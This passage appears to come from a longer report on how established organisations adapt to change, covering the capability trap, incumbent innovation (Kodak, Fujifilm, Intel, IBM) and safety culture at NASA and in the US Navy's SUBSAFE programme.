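A new way of working can also lower output before it raises it. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, report this pattern from more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve their processes. In their model, output equals hours worked multiplied by the capability of the process, or output per hour. Time spent on improvement raises capability, but only after a delay. The delay is a few months for a simple process, such as getting fewer faulty parts from a machine, and can be several years for product development.

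Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and produces one unit an hour. If it moves ten of those hours to improvement, its output drops at once from 40 units a week to 30. If capability then rises by 5% a month, weekly output after t months is 30 × 1.05^t. Output returns to 40 after about six months, and the team needs about a year to make up the units it lost. A manager who reviews the scheme after three months will see output 13% below its old level, and may well cancel it.

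Cutting improvement time has the opposite effect, raising output first and doing damage later. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap. In their example, managers want six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement. Managers see only the higher output, so they think they have cut idle time by three times as much as they really have. When capability erodes and output falls, they assume that people are slacking again and apply more pressure. Companies caught in this cycle also tend to promote people who rescue late projects, who then favour others like themselves. This can make a temporary habit of cutting corners part of the dominant culture.

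In 1994, staff at BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, started using a simulation game in which players who invest in planned maintenance see costs rise before they fall. When the refinery adopted the same policy, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers had already seen this in the game, so they kept the policy. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

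The Lima refinery was burning off butane, which cost it 1.5 million dollars a year. Members of one team had known about the problem, and how to solve it, for eight years, but they had believed that they had no time for improvements and that the problem was outside their control. When the team did act, it stopped the burning in two weeks for 5,000 dollars, so almost none of the eight-year delay came from the difficulty of the work.

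The game came from the chemical company Du Pont. At Du Pont plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Plants were not assigned to the programme at random, so those that joined may have had keener managers to begin with. The initial drop in performance is easier to believe than the size of the later gains, because plants had to take working machines out of service to maintain them.

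### A slow decline and a sudden collapse

A gradual shift leaves an organisation time to change but gives it little reason to start. If the gauge company's sales fall by 3% a year, they will be down 31% after twelve years, yet directors who call an emergency meeting only when sales drop by 10% in a year will never call one. A sudden shift prompts action but leaves little time for it. If sales fall by 31% in a single year, the directors will meet within the month, but they may run out of cash before the new production line is ready. Alarm can also make people hold on to their old routines, as it did at Gilbert's newspapers.

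Steady doubling can combine the disadvantages of sudden and gradual change. The faster a technology improves, the weaker the evidence on which a company must act. Suppose the technology will start to take customers when its capability reaches a certain level, and the company needs 18 months to respond. If capability doubles every 24 months, the company has to start when the technology is at about 60% of that level, which most directors would consider close. If it doubles every six months, the company has to start when the technology is at an eighth of that level and still looks like a toy.

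The punctuated equilibrium model, borrowed from evolutionary biology, gives reasons to doubt that a company can transform itself gradually. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, summarise it as long periods of small changes alternating with short bursts of radical change. Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested the model on American minicomputer makers. A large majority of the transformations they found were rapid and affected most or all areas of a firm's activity at once. Small changes did not accumulate into a transformation. Major changes in the environment and the arrival of a new chief executive both influenced whether a firm transformed itself.

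These results show how firms changed, not whether the change helped them. A firm that tried to transform itself slowly and closed halfway through would not count as a slow transformation, so the successful cases may make speed look more necessary than it is. The results also depend on how short a period counts as rapid, and the minicomputer study covered an unusually turbulent industry. *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (2005) applied the test to 50 American bank holding companies because banking was calmer. It describes the minicomputer study as the only earlier large, long-run test of the model's main claim.

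Small changes may fail to add up because the parts of an organisation depend on one another. At the gauge company, the sales department starts promising customers monthly software corrections, but the quality board still tests each one for fourteen months. After a few angry calls, the sales staff stop making the promise. Changing either department alone achieves nothing, but a company might succeed by first changing both in a small part of the business.

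In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) call a series of changes in which one forces others a cascade. They argue that the risk of failure rises the longer a reorganisation lasts, because it uses time and money needed for ordinary work. A hostile culture can prolong a reorganisation. When Gilbert Amelio tried to centralise Apple in 1997, people used to acting on their own opposed him, and the turmoil continued until the company removed him and brought back Steve Jobs.

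### The risk in changing at all

Hannan and Freeman predicted in 1984 that changing the core of an organisation would make it more likely to fail, at least for a time. Its members have to learn new roles and its customers have to learn what to expect, so it loses some of its advantages over a new organisation. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this idea in *Resetting The Clock* (1993), using the histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose immediately and then declined over time. The size of the effect also depended on the newspaper's age when it changed.

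A temporary rise in risk can still be worth accepting. In an invented example, a newspaper has a 2% chance of closing each year. If it changes, the chance rises to 5% in the first year, 4% in the second and 3% in the third, then settles at 1% because the new version suits its readers better. Changing lowers its chance of surviving the first three years from 94% to 88%. Its overall chance of survival then takes about six more years at the lower risk to catch up with that of a newspaper that never changed. If readers' tastes change again after five years, it will have taken the risk without getting the full benefit. But if standing still would have raised the yearly risk to 10%, changing improves its chance of survival within the first year.

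The Finnish data can't fully separate the risk of changing from the effects of the trouble that prompts a change. A newspaper that is losing readers has more reason to change than a healthy one, and is also more likely to close. The gradual decline in risk after a change is consistent with newspapers recovering from disruption, but it could be partly because the weakest newspapers closed soon after they changed.

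Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett also found that a change made further changes of the same type more likely, and this effect was again strongest at first. Perhaps people who have altered a routine once know how to do it again. That would help firms that change continuously, which Brown and Eisenhardt contrast with the model of long calm and sudden bursts. If the gauge company revised its test procedure every spring, the next revision might be easier and the adaptation lag shorter. But practice at one kind of change may not lead to the kind a company needs. Directors who have reorganised the company three times may do it again because they know how, and leave the fourteen-month test unchanged.

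## How often established firms adapt, and what those that did had done

Most of the companies discussed so far got into trouble, which is largely why researchers chose them. A gauge maker that began selling sensors in time and stayed in business would attract much less attention. Measuring how often established firms adapt therefore requires choosing cases without regard to their outcomes.

### Who sold the new product first

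In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) took 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994, and listed the most significant innovations in each since 1850. Three experts scored every innovation from 1 to 9 on how far its core technology differed from that of the previous generation, and again on how much more it offered customers. An innovation counted as radical if it averaged at least 5 on both scales. The researchers then searched old books and periodicals to find which firm had sold it first, and whether that firm was already selling the product the innovation replaced.

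Among 53 radical innovations with reliable data, incumbents introduced 47% and newcomers 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But newcomers introduced 73% of those from before the end of the Second World War, while incumbents introduced 74% of the later ones.

These percentages imply that incumbents introduced 8 of the 30 older innovations and 17 of the 23 recent ones. If both kinds of firm had been equally likely to introduce each innovation after the war, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would occur about 3.5% of the time. The change between the two periods is harder to explain by chance, so incumbents probably did become more innovative. The 74% figure is only approximate, however, because it is based on 23 products.

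The study measures the share of innovations that incumbents introduced, which is different from the chance that an incumbent will adapt. If one incumbent out of twenty introduces the next product, the incumbents' share is 100% even if the other nineteen close. The study counts the first analogue quartz watch as an incumbent's innovation because Seiko, a dominant maker of mechanical watches, sold it in 1969. But SSIH, a dominant Swiss maker, brought out quartz watches so late that its position had already weakened considerably. Igami's disk-drive data count firms, and only about half of those incumbents ever made the next size of drive.

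Being first to sell a product doesn't guarantee success with it. The list credits Ampex with the videocassette recorder in 1956, but Japanese companies later took the home market. The list includes only products that eventually sold in large numbers, so it leaves out incumbents that launched a radical product and lost money on it.

Chandy and Tellis offer two tentative explanations for the change after the war. One is that radical products had come to need more research than most small firms could pay for. The other is that many large companies had split into divisions with their own budgets, and a division that earns little from the old product has less reason to protect it. Seiko's quartz watch, for example, came out of a contest between two divisions with separate laboratories and factories. Chandy and Tellis had no data on how the other firms in their sample were organised, so they could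 not test the second explanation.

An established firm doesn't always need its own laboratory to adapt. Haloid, a medium-sized maker of photographic copiers that later renamed itself Xerox, read about electrostatic copying in an abstract bulletin published by Kodak. In 1946, after larger firms had turned the technology down, Haloid signed a contract to help pay for its development at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation. Haloid put in 25,000 dollars, a large sum for a company that made 138,000 dollars in 1947, and the US Signal Corps added 120,000 dollars.

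More recent research also suggests that incumbents do better than their reputation. In a working paper described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul found that incumbents were more likely than smaller firms to pursue technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed. In an excerpt on NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, Eggers takes this as evidence that incumbents can adopt radical technologies, since those that try usually do well. But firms presumably try when they expect to succeed, so those that held back might not have done as well.

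### Fonts that bought time

Typesetting machines turned a writer's text into the columns of type a printer needed. The new machines of the late nineteenth century cast type from hot metal. *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008) traces three later changes, first to machines that set type photographically, then to ones that used cathode-ray tubes, and then to laser imagesetters.

Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, followed the typesetter industry from 1886 to 1990. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, summarise her evidence as showing that incumbents invested at least as much as newcomers in each new generation of technology but still built inferior machines. Tripsas argues that specialised complementary assets, including fonts and sales and service networks, protected the incumbents from the defeat that their technical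 skills alone would have led one to expect.

In an interview for UC Santa Barbara's *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology*, Tripsas singled out the incumbents' large libraries of typefaces, which other firms found difficult to replicate. These libraries gave the incumbents time to adapt. Suppose a newspaper has set its headlines in the same typeface for forty years, and a start-up offers it a faster machine with thirty typefaces but not that one. The newspaper will probably wait for its usual supplier to bring out a similar machine, even if that machine is two years late and somewhat worse.

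The Lawlers' *Fonts were not always universal*, a blog post about the trade, adds that manufacturers deliberately made their machines incompatible with one another's fonts, so a customer who changed machines had to replace its fonts too. The post also says that manufacturers widely pirated one another's designs and sold them under similar names. That weakens the claim that rivals couldn't reproduce a library, though copying hundreds of typefaces for a new machine would still have taken time.

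PostScript, a computer language from Adobe, removed much of this protection. According to Typotheque's *New Faces*, it was the first software that let people design and distribute fonts independently of the makers of the printing systems. The typefaces themselves kept some of their value. Adobe licensed fonts from Mergenthaler Linotype, including designs from the 1800s.

Customers' habits can protect an incumbent in a similar way. LMU's *New article on incumbent inertia* (2024) describes a theoretical paper in which the marketing researchers Bohlmann, Stanko and Spanjol point out that customers learn too. A chemical plant that has used the same gauges for decades has trained its technicians on them, stocked spare parts and written the model numbers into its safety paperwork. Replacing all this costs money, so the plant may keep buying gauges for years after a better sensor exists, which gives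 the gauge company more time to change.

But Bohlmann and colleagues suspect that this advantage can bring on an incumbent's internal problems sooner. Loyal customers keep sales steady, so the directors see no reason to hurry, and the company gets even better at serving people who don't want anything new. The paper offers propositions for others to test, so how often this happens is unknown.

Spare time is also more useful to a firm that already has some of the new knowledge. *Knowledge, firm boundaries, and innovation* examines robot makers whose mechanically controlled machines sold on their lifting power, as more accurate, electrically controlled robots arrived. It argues that a firm facing such a change benefits from having both the technical knowledge and the links to customers in-house.

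### Kodak and Fujifilm

Kodak and Fujifilm are a well-known example of two established firms that faced the same change with different results. Both made most of their money from photographic film, and both saw digital photography coming decades before their customers switched to it.

| | Kodak | Fujifilm |
|---|---|---|
| Early knowledge | Built a digital camera in 1975 and studied the threat to film in 1981 | Developed a digital X-ray system in the early 1980s |
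| Digital photography | Launched Photo CD in 1992 and led US digital camera sales in 2005 | Showed a fully digital camera in 1988 |
| Other businesses | Bought a drug company in 1988 and sold it in 1994, spun off its chemicals business in 1994, sold its medical imaging business in 2007 | Took control of the copier maker Fuji Xerox in 2001, expanded in films for flat screens, entered cosmetics in 2007, bought a drug company in 2008 |
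| Result | Filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012 | Stayed profitable after film sales collapsed |

Kodak had an unusually precise warning about digital photography. Vincent Barabba, then its head of market intelligence, later recalled that, according to a 1981 study, digital photography could replace film, but Kodak had about ten years to prepare. It had nearly twenty, because demand for colour film did not peak until around 2000. Kodak spent much of that time on digital research, and Wu and colleagues calculate that by the early 1990s digital imaging accounted for 40 to 50% of its patents.

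Much of this work still used film. With Photo CD, people took pictures on film and a photofinisher scanned the negatives onto a disc. The Advanced Photo System was another hybrid that used film. In her interview, Tripsas attributes the failures of both Kodak and Polaroid to their managers' mental models. Rosabeth Moss Kanter of Harvard, who had advised Kodak, told the Economist in 2012 that its executives wanted products to be perfect, while technology companies launched products and then fixed them. That would make Kodak a real counterpart of the gauge company.

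Wu and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a firm could choose a hybrid without any such bias. They distinguish technologies that preserve the value of a firm's complementary assets from those that disrupt it. Kodak's film factories, relationships with shops and network of photofinishers would all earn money from a hybrid but little from a purely digital camera.

In an invented example, a hybrid has a 30% chance of winning the market and a digital camera has a 60% chance. With its existing assets, Kodak would make $100 million a year from a successful hybrid and $40 million from a successful camera. Kodak prefers the hybrid because its expected income is $30 million a year (0.3 × 100), compared with $24 million for the camera (0.6 × 40). A newcomer with no photofinishers would make $40 million a year from either product if it succeeded, so it prefers the camera, with an expected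 income of $24 million compared with $12 million for the hybrid. Both firms calculate correctly, but the newcomer's choice is twice as likely to win.

The same assets can therefore help a firm survive and affect which technology it chooses. Wu and colleagues give NCR, a maker of cash registers, as another example. In 1953 it bought a company whose computer used binary arithmetic. NCR wanted its large sales force to sell computers to businesses. But a senior engineer recalled that talk of a binary machine scared the salesmen, and NCR redesigned the computer to use decimal arithmetic. Wu and colleagues' model proves only that such choices can be rational. Kodak's products would look the same whether its managers chose hybrids after a sober calculation or because they couldn't imagine photography without film.

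Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, raises a bigger difficulty for the cultural explanation in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016). Colour film was very hard to make, with up to 24 layers of chemicals on each roll, so only a handful of companies could compete. Digital cameras used general-purpose electronics, and any manufacturer could buy the main parts, so profits were bound to be thin for everybody, whatever Kodak's managers believed. Phones then took much of the camera market. Shih has an interest in an account that spares Kodak's managers, but the later history of the camera business supports him. Kodak led US digital camera sales in 2005 and still went bankrupt in 2012.

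If Shih is right, Kodak could have succeeded in digital cameras and still lost most of its profit. Fujifilm didn't replace its film profits with cameras either. Film and related products brought in well over half of its profits in 2000, and within ten years world demand for colour film had fallen by about 90%. Shigetaka Komori, who became president in 2000, had the company's researchers review what they knew how to do and look for other markets that needed it. A plastic used as a base for film also protects the polarisers in flat screens. Chemists who had learned to stop photographs from fading applied their knowledge of oxidation to skin cream. In 2006 Komori also announced 5,000 job cuts in the photographic business.

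Fujifilm may have had the more adaptable culture, but nobody compared the two companies' cultures at the time with anything like Chatman and colleagues' surveys. The companies also differed in ways that are easier to check. Fujifilm had owned half of Fuji Xerox since 1962 and raised its stake to 75% in 2001, and copiers and printers came to provide roughly two fifths of the group's sales. Komori's actions after film sales collapsed contributed little to that business. The market for flat-screen materials was also growing quickly in East Asia, where Fujifilm already had factories and customers.

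Kodak had tried to diversify more than a decade earlier. It bought Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion in 1988 but sold it, partly to reduce its debts. The chemicals business it spun off in 1994, now Eastman Chemical, is still a large company. So Kodak's managers were willing to enter new industries, but they had sold or spun off several other businesses by the time they most needed them. Culture probably explains the delays and the hybrids better than it explains why one company survived and the other went bankrupt.

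### Intel's factory rule

Intel was founded in 1968 to make memory chips, and it left that business before its leaders had decided to. Its managers still thought of it as a memory company long after it started selling microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Robert Burgelman of Stanford reconstructed the change from interviews and company data in *Fading Memories* (1994). Japanese manufacturers reduced Intel's share of the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) from 83% in 1974 to about 1% by 1984.

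Intel's factories could process only a limited number of silicon wafers, for either memory chips (DRAM) or other products. Planners from finance and manufacturing met every month to divide the wafers by a rule that favoured the products with the highest margin per wafer. If a wafer of DRAM earned 500 dollars and a wafer of processors earned 2,000, for example, they would make as many processors as Intel could sell and use the remaining wafers for DRAM. Each time Japanese competition pushed down the price of memory, planners following this rule moved a little more capacity away from it.

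By late 1984 only one of Intel's eight factories was making DRAM, though DRAM still took about a third of the research budget. In the middle of 1985 Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, asked its chairman, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get out of memory chips. Grove suggested that they do it themselves, and Intel soon gave up DRAM. The decision was painful, but by then very little of the factories' output was DRAM.

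Intel's rule of dividing factory capacity by profit margin moved production away from its old product, memory, because memory had become less profitable than its newer product, processors. The rankings in the disk-drive research had favoured the old product. At Polaroid, Intel's rule would have led to more film production. Intel was also lucky that IBM had chosen an Intel processor for its personal computer, launched in 1981.

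Luck doesn't fully explain Intel's adaptation. Its top managers could have exempted memory, the company's founding product, from the rule, but chose not to. Middle managers could act on the figures while their superiors still thought of Intel as a memory company. Burgelman emphasises this, which fits the norm of open argument described earlier. A company whose managers were as fearful as Nokia's might have followed the same rule only until a senior executive objected.

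### Two businesses under one management

Separate units helped at the newspapers Gilbert examined and in the study that revised his findings. O'Reilly and Tushman recommend a version of this, which they call the ambidextrous organisation. The new business gets its own staff, processes, pay and culture, but its head belongs to the same senior team as the head of the old business. That team decides what the two businesses share and settles disputes between them.

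At the gauge company, for example, the sensor unit would have its own building and its own quality board, which would approve corrections within a week. It would still use the company's name and its contacts at chemical plants. If the gauge sales staff refused to introduce the sensor to a customer, the unit's head could take the matter to the directors the same day. A completely independent sensor firm would avoid the fourteen-month test but would also lose the customers, the company's main advantage over a start-up.

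O'Reilly and Tushman reported their main evidence in a 2004 Harvard Business Review article, which compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by established firms according to how they were structured. Of the 15 attempts that used an ambidextrous design, more than 90% achieved their goals. About a quarter of the seven that stayed inside existing departments produced real innovations. The other 13 relied on cross-functional teams or on separate teams without support from the top, and none produced real innovations. When firms changed structure along the way, performance improved in seven of the eight cases that moved to an ambidextrous design and fell in two of the three that abandoned one.

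The gap is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but structure may not explain all of it. Directors who give a project its own building and a place in senior management probably believe in it already, and they may also give it better people and more patience. O'Reilly and Tushman also classified the projects' structures themselves, knowing the results, and a successful project can look better supported in hindsight. A trial that assigned structures at random would separate these effects, but few boards would agree to one.

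Separation is also hard to maintain. IBM developed its personal computer in Florida, far from its mainframe managers, with a small team that bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* lists the computer as one of three cases in which incumbents profited from a new technology, and finds that how long the gains lasted depended on later organisational changes. IBM brought the personal computer business back under closer central control during the 1980s, while makers of compatible machines took much of the market.

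A company may have good reasons to end the separation between its old and new businesses. If the new unit sells a faulty sensor under the company's name, customers will trust the company's gauges less too. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson observe that economists have said little about why incumbents can't simply duplicate what successful newcomers do, and they look for an answer in such conflicts between the old and new businesses. The shared assets that make it worthwhile to keep the two together also cause conflicts between them. The senior team has to settle these conflicts, and its members have usually built their careers in the old business.

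### IBM after 1993

IBM's recovery in the 1990s is one of the turnarounds most often credited to culture. The company lost about 8 billion dollars in 1993, the year it hired Louis Gerstner, an outsider who had run the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco. It made a profit of about 3 billion in 1994. Employment fell from about 300,000 at the end of 1992 to about 220,000 two years later. By 2001, the year before Gerstner stepped down as chief executive, revenue from services such as running other companies' computer systems had grown to about 35 billion dollars, roughly 40% of IBM's total.

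In his memoir, *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?* (2002), Gerstner wrote that he had come to see culture as the whole game, not just one aspect of it. He described a company absorbed in its own rules, where departments competed and could block decisions they disliked. He tied executives' bonuses to the whole company's results instead of those of their own units. He also dropped the dress code of dark suits and white shirts.

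The order of events suggests that culture mattered less at first than Gerstner implies. IBM was profitable again within two years of his arrival, which is little time to change what hundreds of thousands of people take for granted. By then he had cut jobs, reduced mainframe prices and cancelled a plan to break up the company. The recovery also looks larger in the accounts than it was, because the 1993 loss included a restructuring charge of 8.9 billion dollars before tax. A change of culture could better explain the growth in services, which required departments that had competed with each other to work for the same customer. But demand for such services was rising everywhere in the 1990s, and IBM's accounts can't show how much of the growth came from employees behaving differently.

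Six years into Gerstner's reforms, IBM's managers were still sacrificing new business to protect current results. In September 1999 he read that a division had stopped funding a promising new project to meet its financial targets. The company responded in 2000 by giving selected new businesses their own experienced leaders, protected budgets and regular reviews with senior executives, much as O'Reilly and Tushman advise. The two researchers and a former IBM executive later reported that these businesses had added 15.2 billion dollars of revenue by 2005. IBM's managers had picked the most promising ideas for the programme, so some of that revenue would probably have come anyway.

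### What the adapters shared

Intel, Fujifilm and IBM each had a second line of business that was already earning money when the main one failed. The typesetting firms had fonts that kept their value from one machine to the next. Even Nokia, after selling its phone business, carried on as a maker of network equipment. None of these companies had to invent a replacement during a crisis, because they had already done much of the slow work described in the previous section. A company can prepare in advance, for instance by keeping a small business it might otherwise sell.

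Other features shared by the firms that adapted are weaker explanations for their success, because Kodak had them too. Intel and IBM both had leaders who could look at the company as an outsider would. Gerstner was an outsider, and Grove imagined his own replacement. But Kodak also hired an outsider in 1993, George Fisher of Motorola, who had a stronger background in electronics than Gerstner. Kodak also had several businesses besides its main one. A list of features common to successful firms is of little use until someone checks how many failed firms had them too.

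Four successes are also too few to rule out coincidence. Suppose a researcher checks ten traits that do not affect survival, each found in 60% of all incumbents. The chance that all four survivors share a given trait is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If the traits are independent, the researcher has about a 75% chance of finding at least one that all four share, even though none of them helped the firms survive.

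Whether a firm seems to have adapted can also depend on when it is assessed. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (2004) cited Kodak, IBM and Motorola as incumbents that had profited from new technology, but warned that three such cases could not support far-reaching conclusions. Kodak was bankrupt by 2012. That year, IBM's revenue began 22 consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline, as its customers moved to cloud computing services that other companies had been quicker to build.

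## How hazardous industries changed their safety practice, and when they did not

Safety practice can get worse for decades without the warning that falling sales would give, because most shortcuts have no visible consequence.

At the gauge company, technicians are supposed to spend an hour inspecting the shield in the test bay before each pressure test. One busy week they skip the inspection, and nothing happens. If they keep skipping it, and each skip adds a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident, they have an 82% chance of getting through 100 tests without one. By then they will have saved 100 hours, and a new technician may well conclude that the inspection was never necessary.

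Even a long run of successes is weak evidence about a rare danger. NASA flew its space shuttles 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 without losing one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the 25th flight, reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. An outsider who had first thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have lowered their confidence in the engineers' figure only from 50% to 44%.

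### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the cold that morning had stiffened them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the launch by what she called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safe practice because nothing bad has followed yet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same process in the loss of Challenger and of a second shuttle, Columbia. For the O-rings, it went like this:

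1. After an early flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The design allowed for no such damage.
2. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, partly because the second ring would act as a backup. They recommended flying on.
3. This decision became a precedent. When later flights came back with eroded rings, engineers saw the damage as something they had predicted.
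4. As the damage got worse, they extended the range they considered acceptable. They treated each safe landing as evidence that the joint had a margin of safety.
5. Managers downgraded the joint from the most critical category to one for parts with a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch they closed the problem in the reporting system.

In January 1985 a space shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring in a booster joint and reached the second, so the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work had low priority because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

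In January 1986, on the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. Thirty-four people in three places discussed it by telephone for two and a half hours. The engineers wanted no launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA normally required engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but that night it required them to prove that it was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had no figures to prove that cold was dangerous, because nobody had done the tests.

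Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. A senior vice president told those present to put on their management hats. The managers voted without the engineers and withdrew the objection. When a NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. No one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

Feynman had compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill him, whereas NASA's managers judged each flight safe by their own procedures. The difference matters for reform because NASA could have prevented another accident by replacing managers who knowingly gambled, but if they sincerely thought the joint was safe, their successors would probably have adopted the same belief when they took over the paperwork.

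Vaughan's account explains NASA's calm better than it explains Thiokol's change of mind. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe, so not everyone saw the damage as normal. Thiokol's managers had just heard their own engineers object, and an important customer was plainly annoyed, so commercial pressure may be enough to explain their vote. The damage had become normal to NASA's managers, whose culture was dominant there and whose view decided whether the shuttle flew.

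Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation either. But the reviews and risk classifications cited in that chapter date from before the accidents, so hindsight cannot have altered them.

### From Challenger to Columbia

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The accident investigation board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam.

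NASA made many changes after the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, had called for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and independence from the programmes it supervised. NASA created a headquarters safety office within six months, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that its head did not get direct authority. Safety staff at NASA's space centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and it was still in place in 2003.

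Other protections weakened later. In 1996 NASA began to hand most of the shuttle's daily operations to a single contractor. NASA cut mandatory inspections by more than half and lost many experienced engineers. That year an advisory panel found that the changes had created no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risk. By 2003 the manager responsible for the shuttle's safety had only one person on the safety staff.

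Meanwhile, foam damage had gone through the same steps as O-ring erosion. The original design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but it hit so often that managers budgeted for replacing damaged tiles. They called such damage "in-family", meaning within the range of past experience. NASA had introduced this label after Challenger to direct attention to unfamiliar problems, but it also led people to pay less attention to familiar ones. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

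The day after Columbia's launch, engineers at several centres saw the debris strike on film and began studying it without waiting for orders. They asked for photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They told another team to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures without explaining how, but the engineers needed the pictures to prove that the damage was dangerous. The engineers had to rely on a computer model instead, and the piece of debris was 400 times larger than any for which it had been validated. Safety representatives attended the meetings this time, but they only listened and agreed.

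NASA seems to have relapsed in some respects and never changed in others. The board wrote that managers had undone the post-Challenger reforms over time, but also that dangerous parts of the 1986 culture had remained. Inspections and staff numbers declined after a period of improvement. The funding of safety offices never changed, and managers probably never gave up the assumption that a shuttle that kept landing was safe. In Schein's terms, NASA had replaced artifacts but kept the underlying assumption. The new boards and procedures may even have strengthened that assumption, because people thought that with so many checks, the foam problem must be under control.

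The shuttle flew 87 missions between the accidents without a major incident, so its record gave NASA little reason to revise its view of the risk. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of a run that long was 42%.

NASA did act on some warnings. It kept a list of 5,396 hazards and grounded shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts. Engineers could easily see how those faults would destroy a shuttle. But foam seemed too light to break a wing, and nobody had tested whether it could.

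### The Navy after Thresher

The US Navy had carried out a more lasting reform long before Challenger. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people aboard (Eccles, 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*). Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room and that the spray had shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor.

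The Navy already had a warning about such joints. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers had used ultrasound, then a new technique, to test 145 of about 3,000 brazed pipe joints. About 14% were below standard. At that rate, the submarine would have had about 400 substandard joints, but nobody delayed Thresher to test the rest.

The Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive (NAVSEA, 2016). Within two months it had started the SUBSAFE programme, and it issued the certification rules that December. A submarine had to pass independent certification before it could return to its full depth. This put pressure on the people who wanted to use the submarine, because every month of delay limited what they could do with it.

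SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of the hull and keeping the systems that let a submarine recover from flooding in working order. For every critical part, the shipyard must have evidence that someone can check, such as a test record for the metal or a measurement of the weld. If a valve looks perfect but its record is missing, the inspector must treat it as unproven. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, whereas at Thiokol the engineers had to prove that launching would be dangerous.

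The programme also divides authority. The manager of a submarine project controls its budget and schedule but can't waive a safety requirement. A waiver needs approval from both the engineers who set the technical requirements and a separate organisation that verifies compliance. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who then headed the office that sets the requirements, explained the system to a congressional committee in 2003 in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*. NASA had a comparable division on paper, but its safety staff got their funding from the managers they were meant to restrain.

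The Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years, according to Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired its oversight committee. It did lose Scorpion, which had not been certified, in 1968, with 99 people aboard. The Navy maintains that SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion, though the cause of the loss is still disputed.

Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost three submarines in accidents, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost eight more in the next 50 years, but it lost only one. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of so few losses would have been about 0.2%. SUBSAFE was not the only reason for the improvement, because the Navy was also retiring its old diesel submarines and training crews better. But in 2005 the SUBSAFE-certified submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high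 speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port with a crushed bow.

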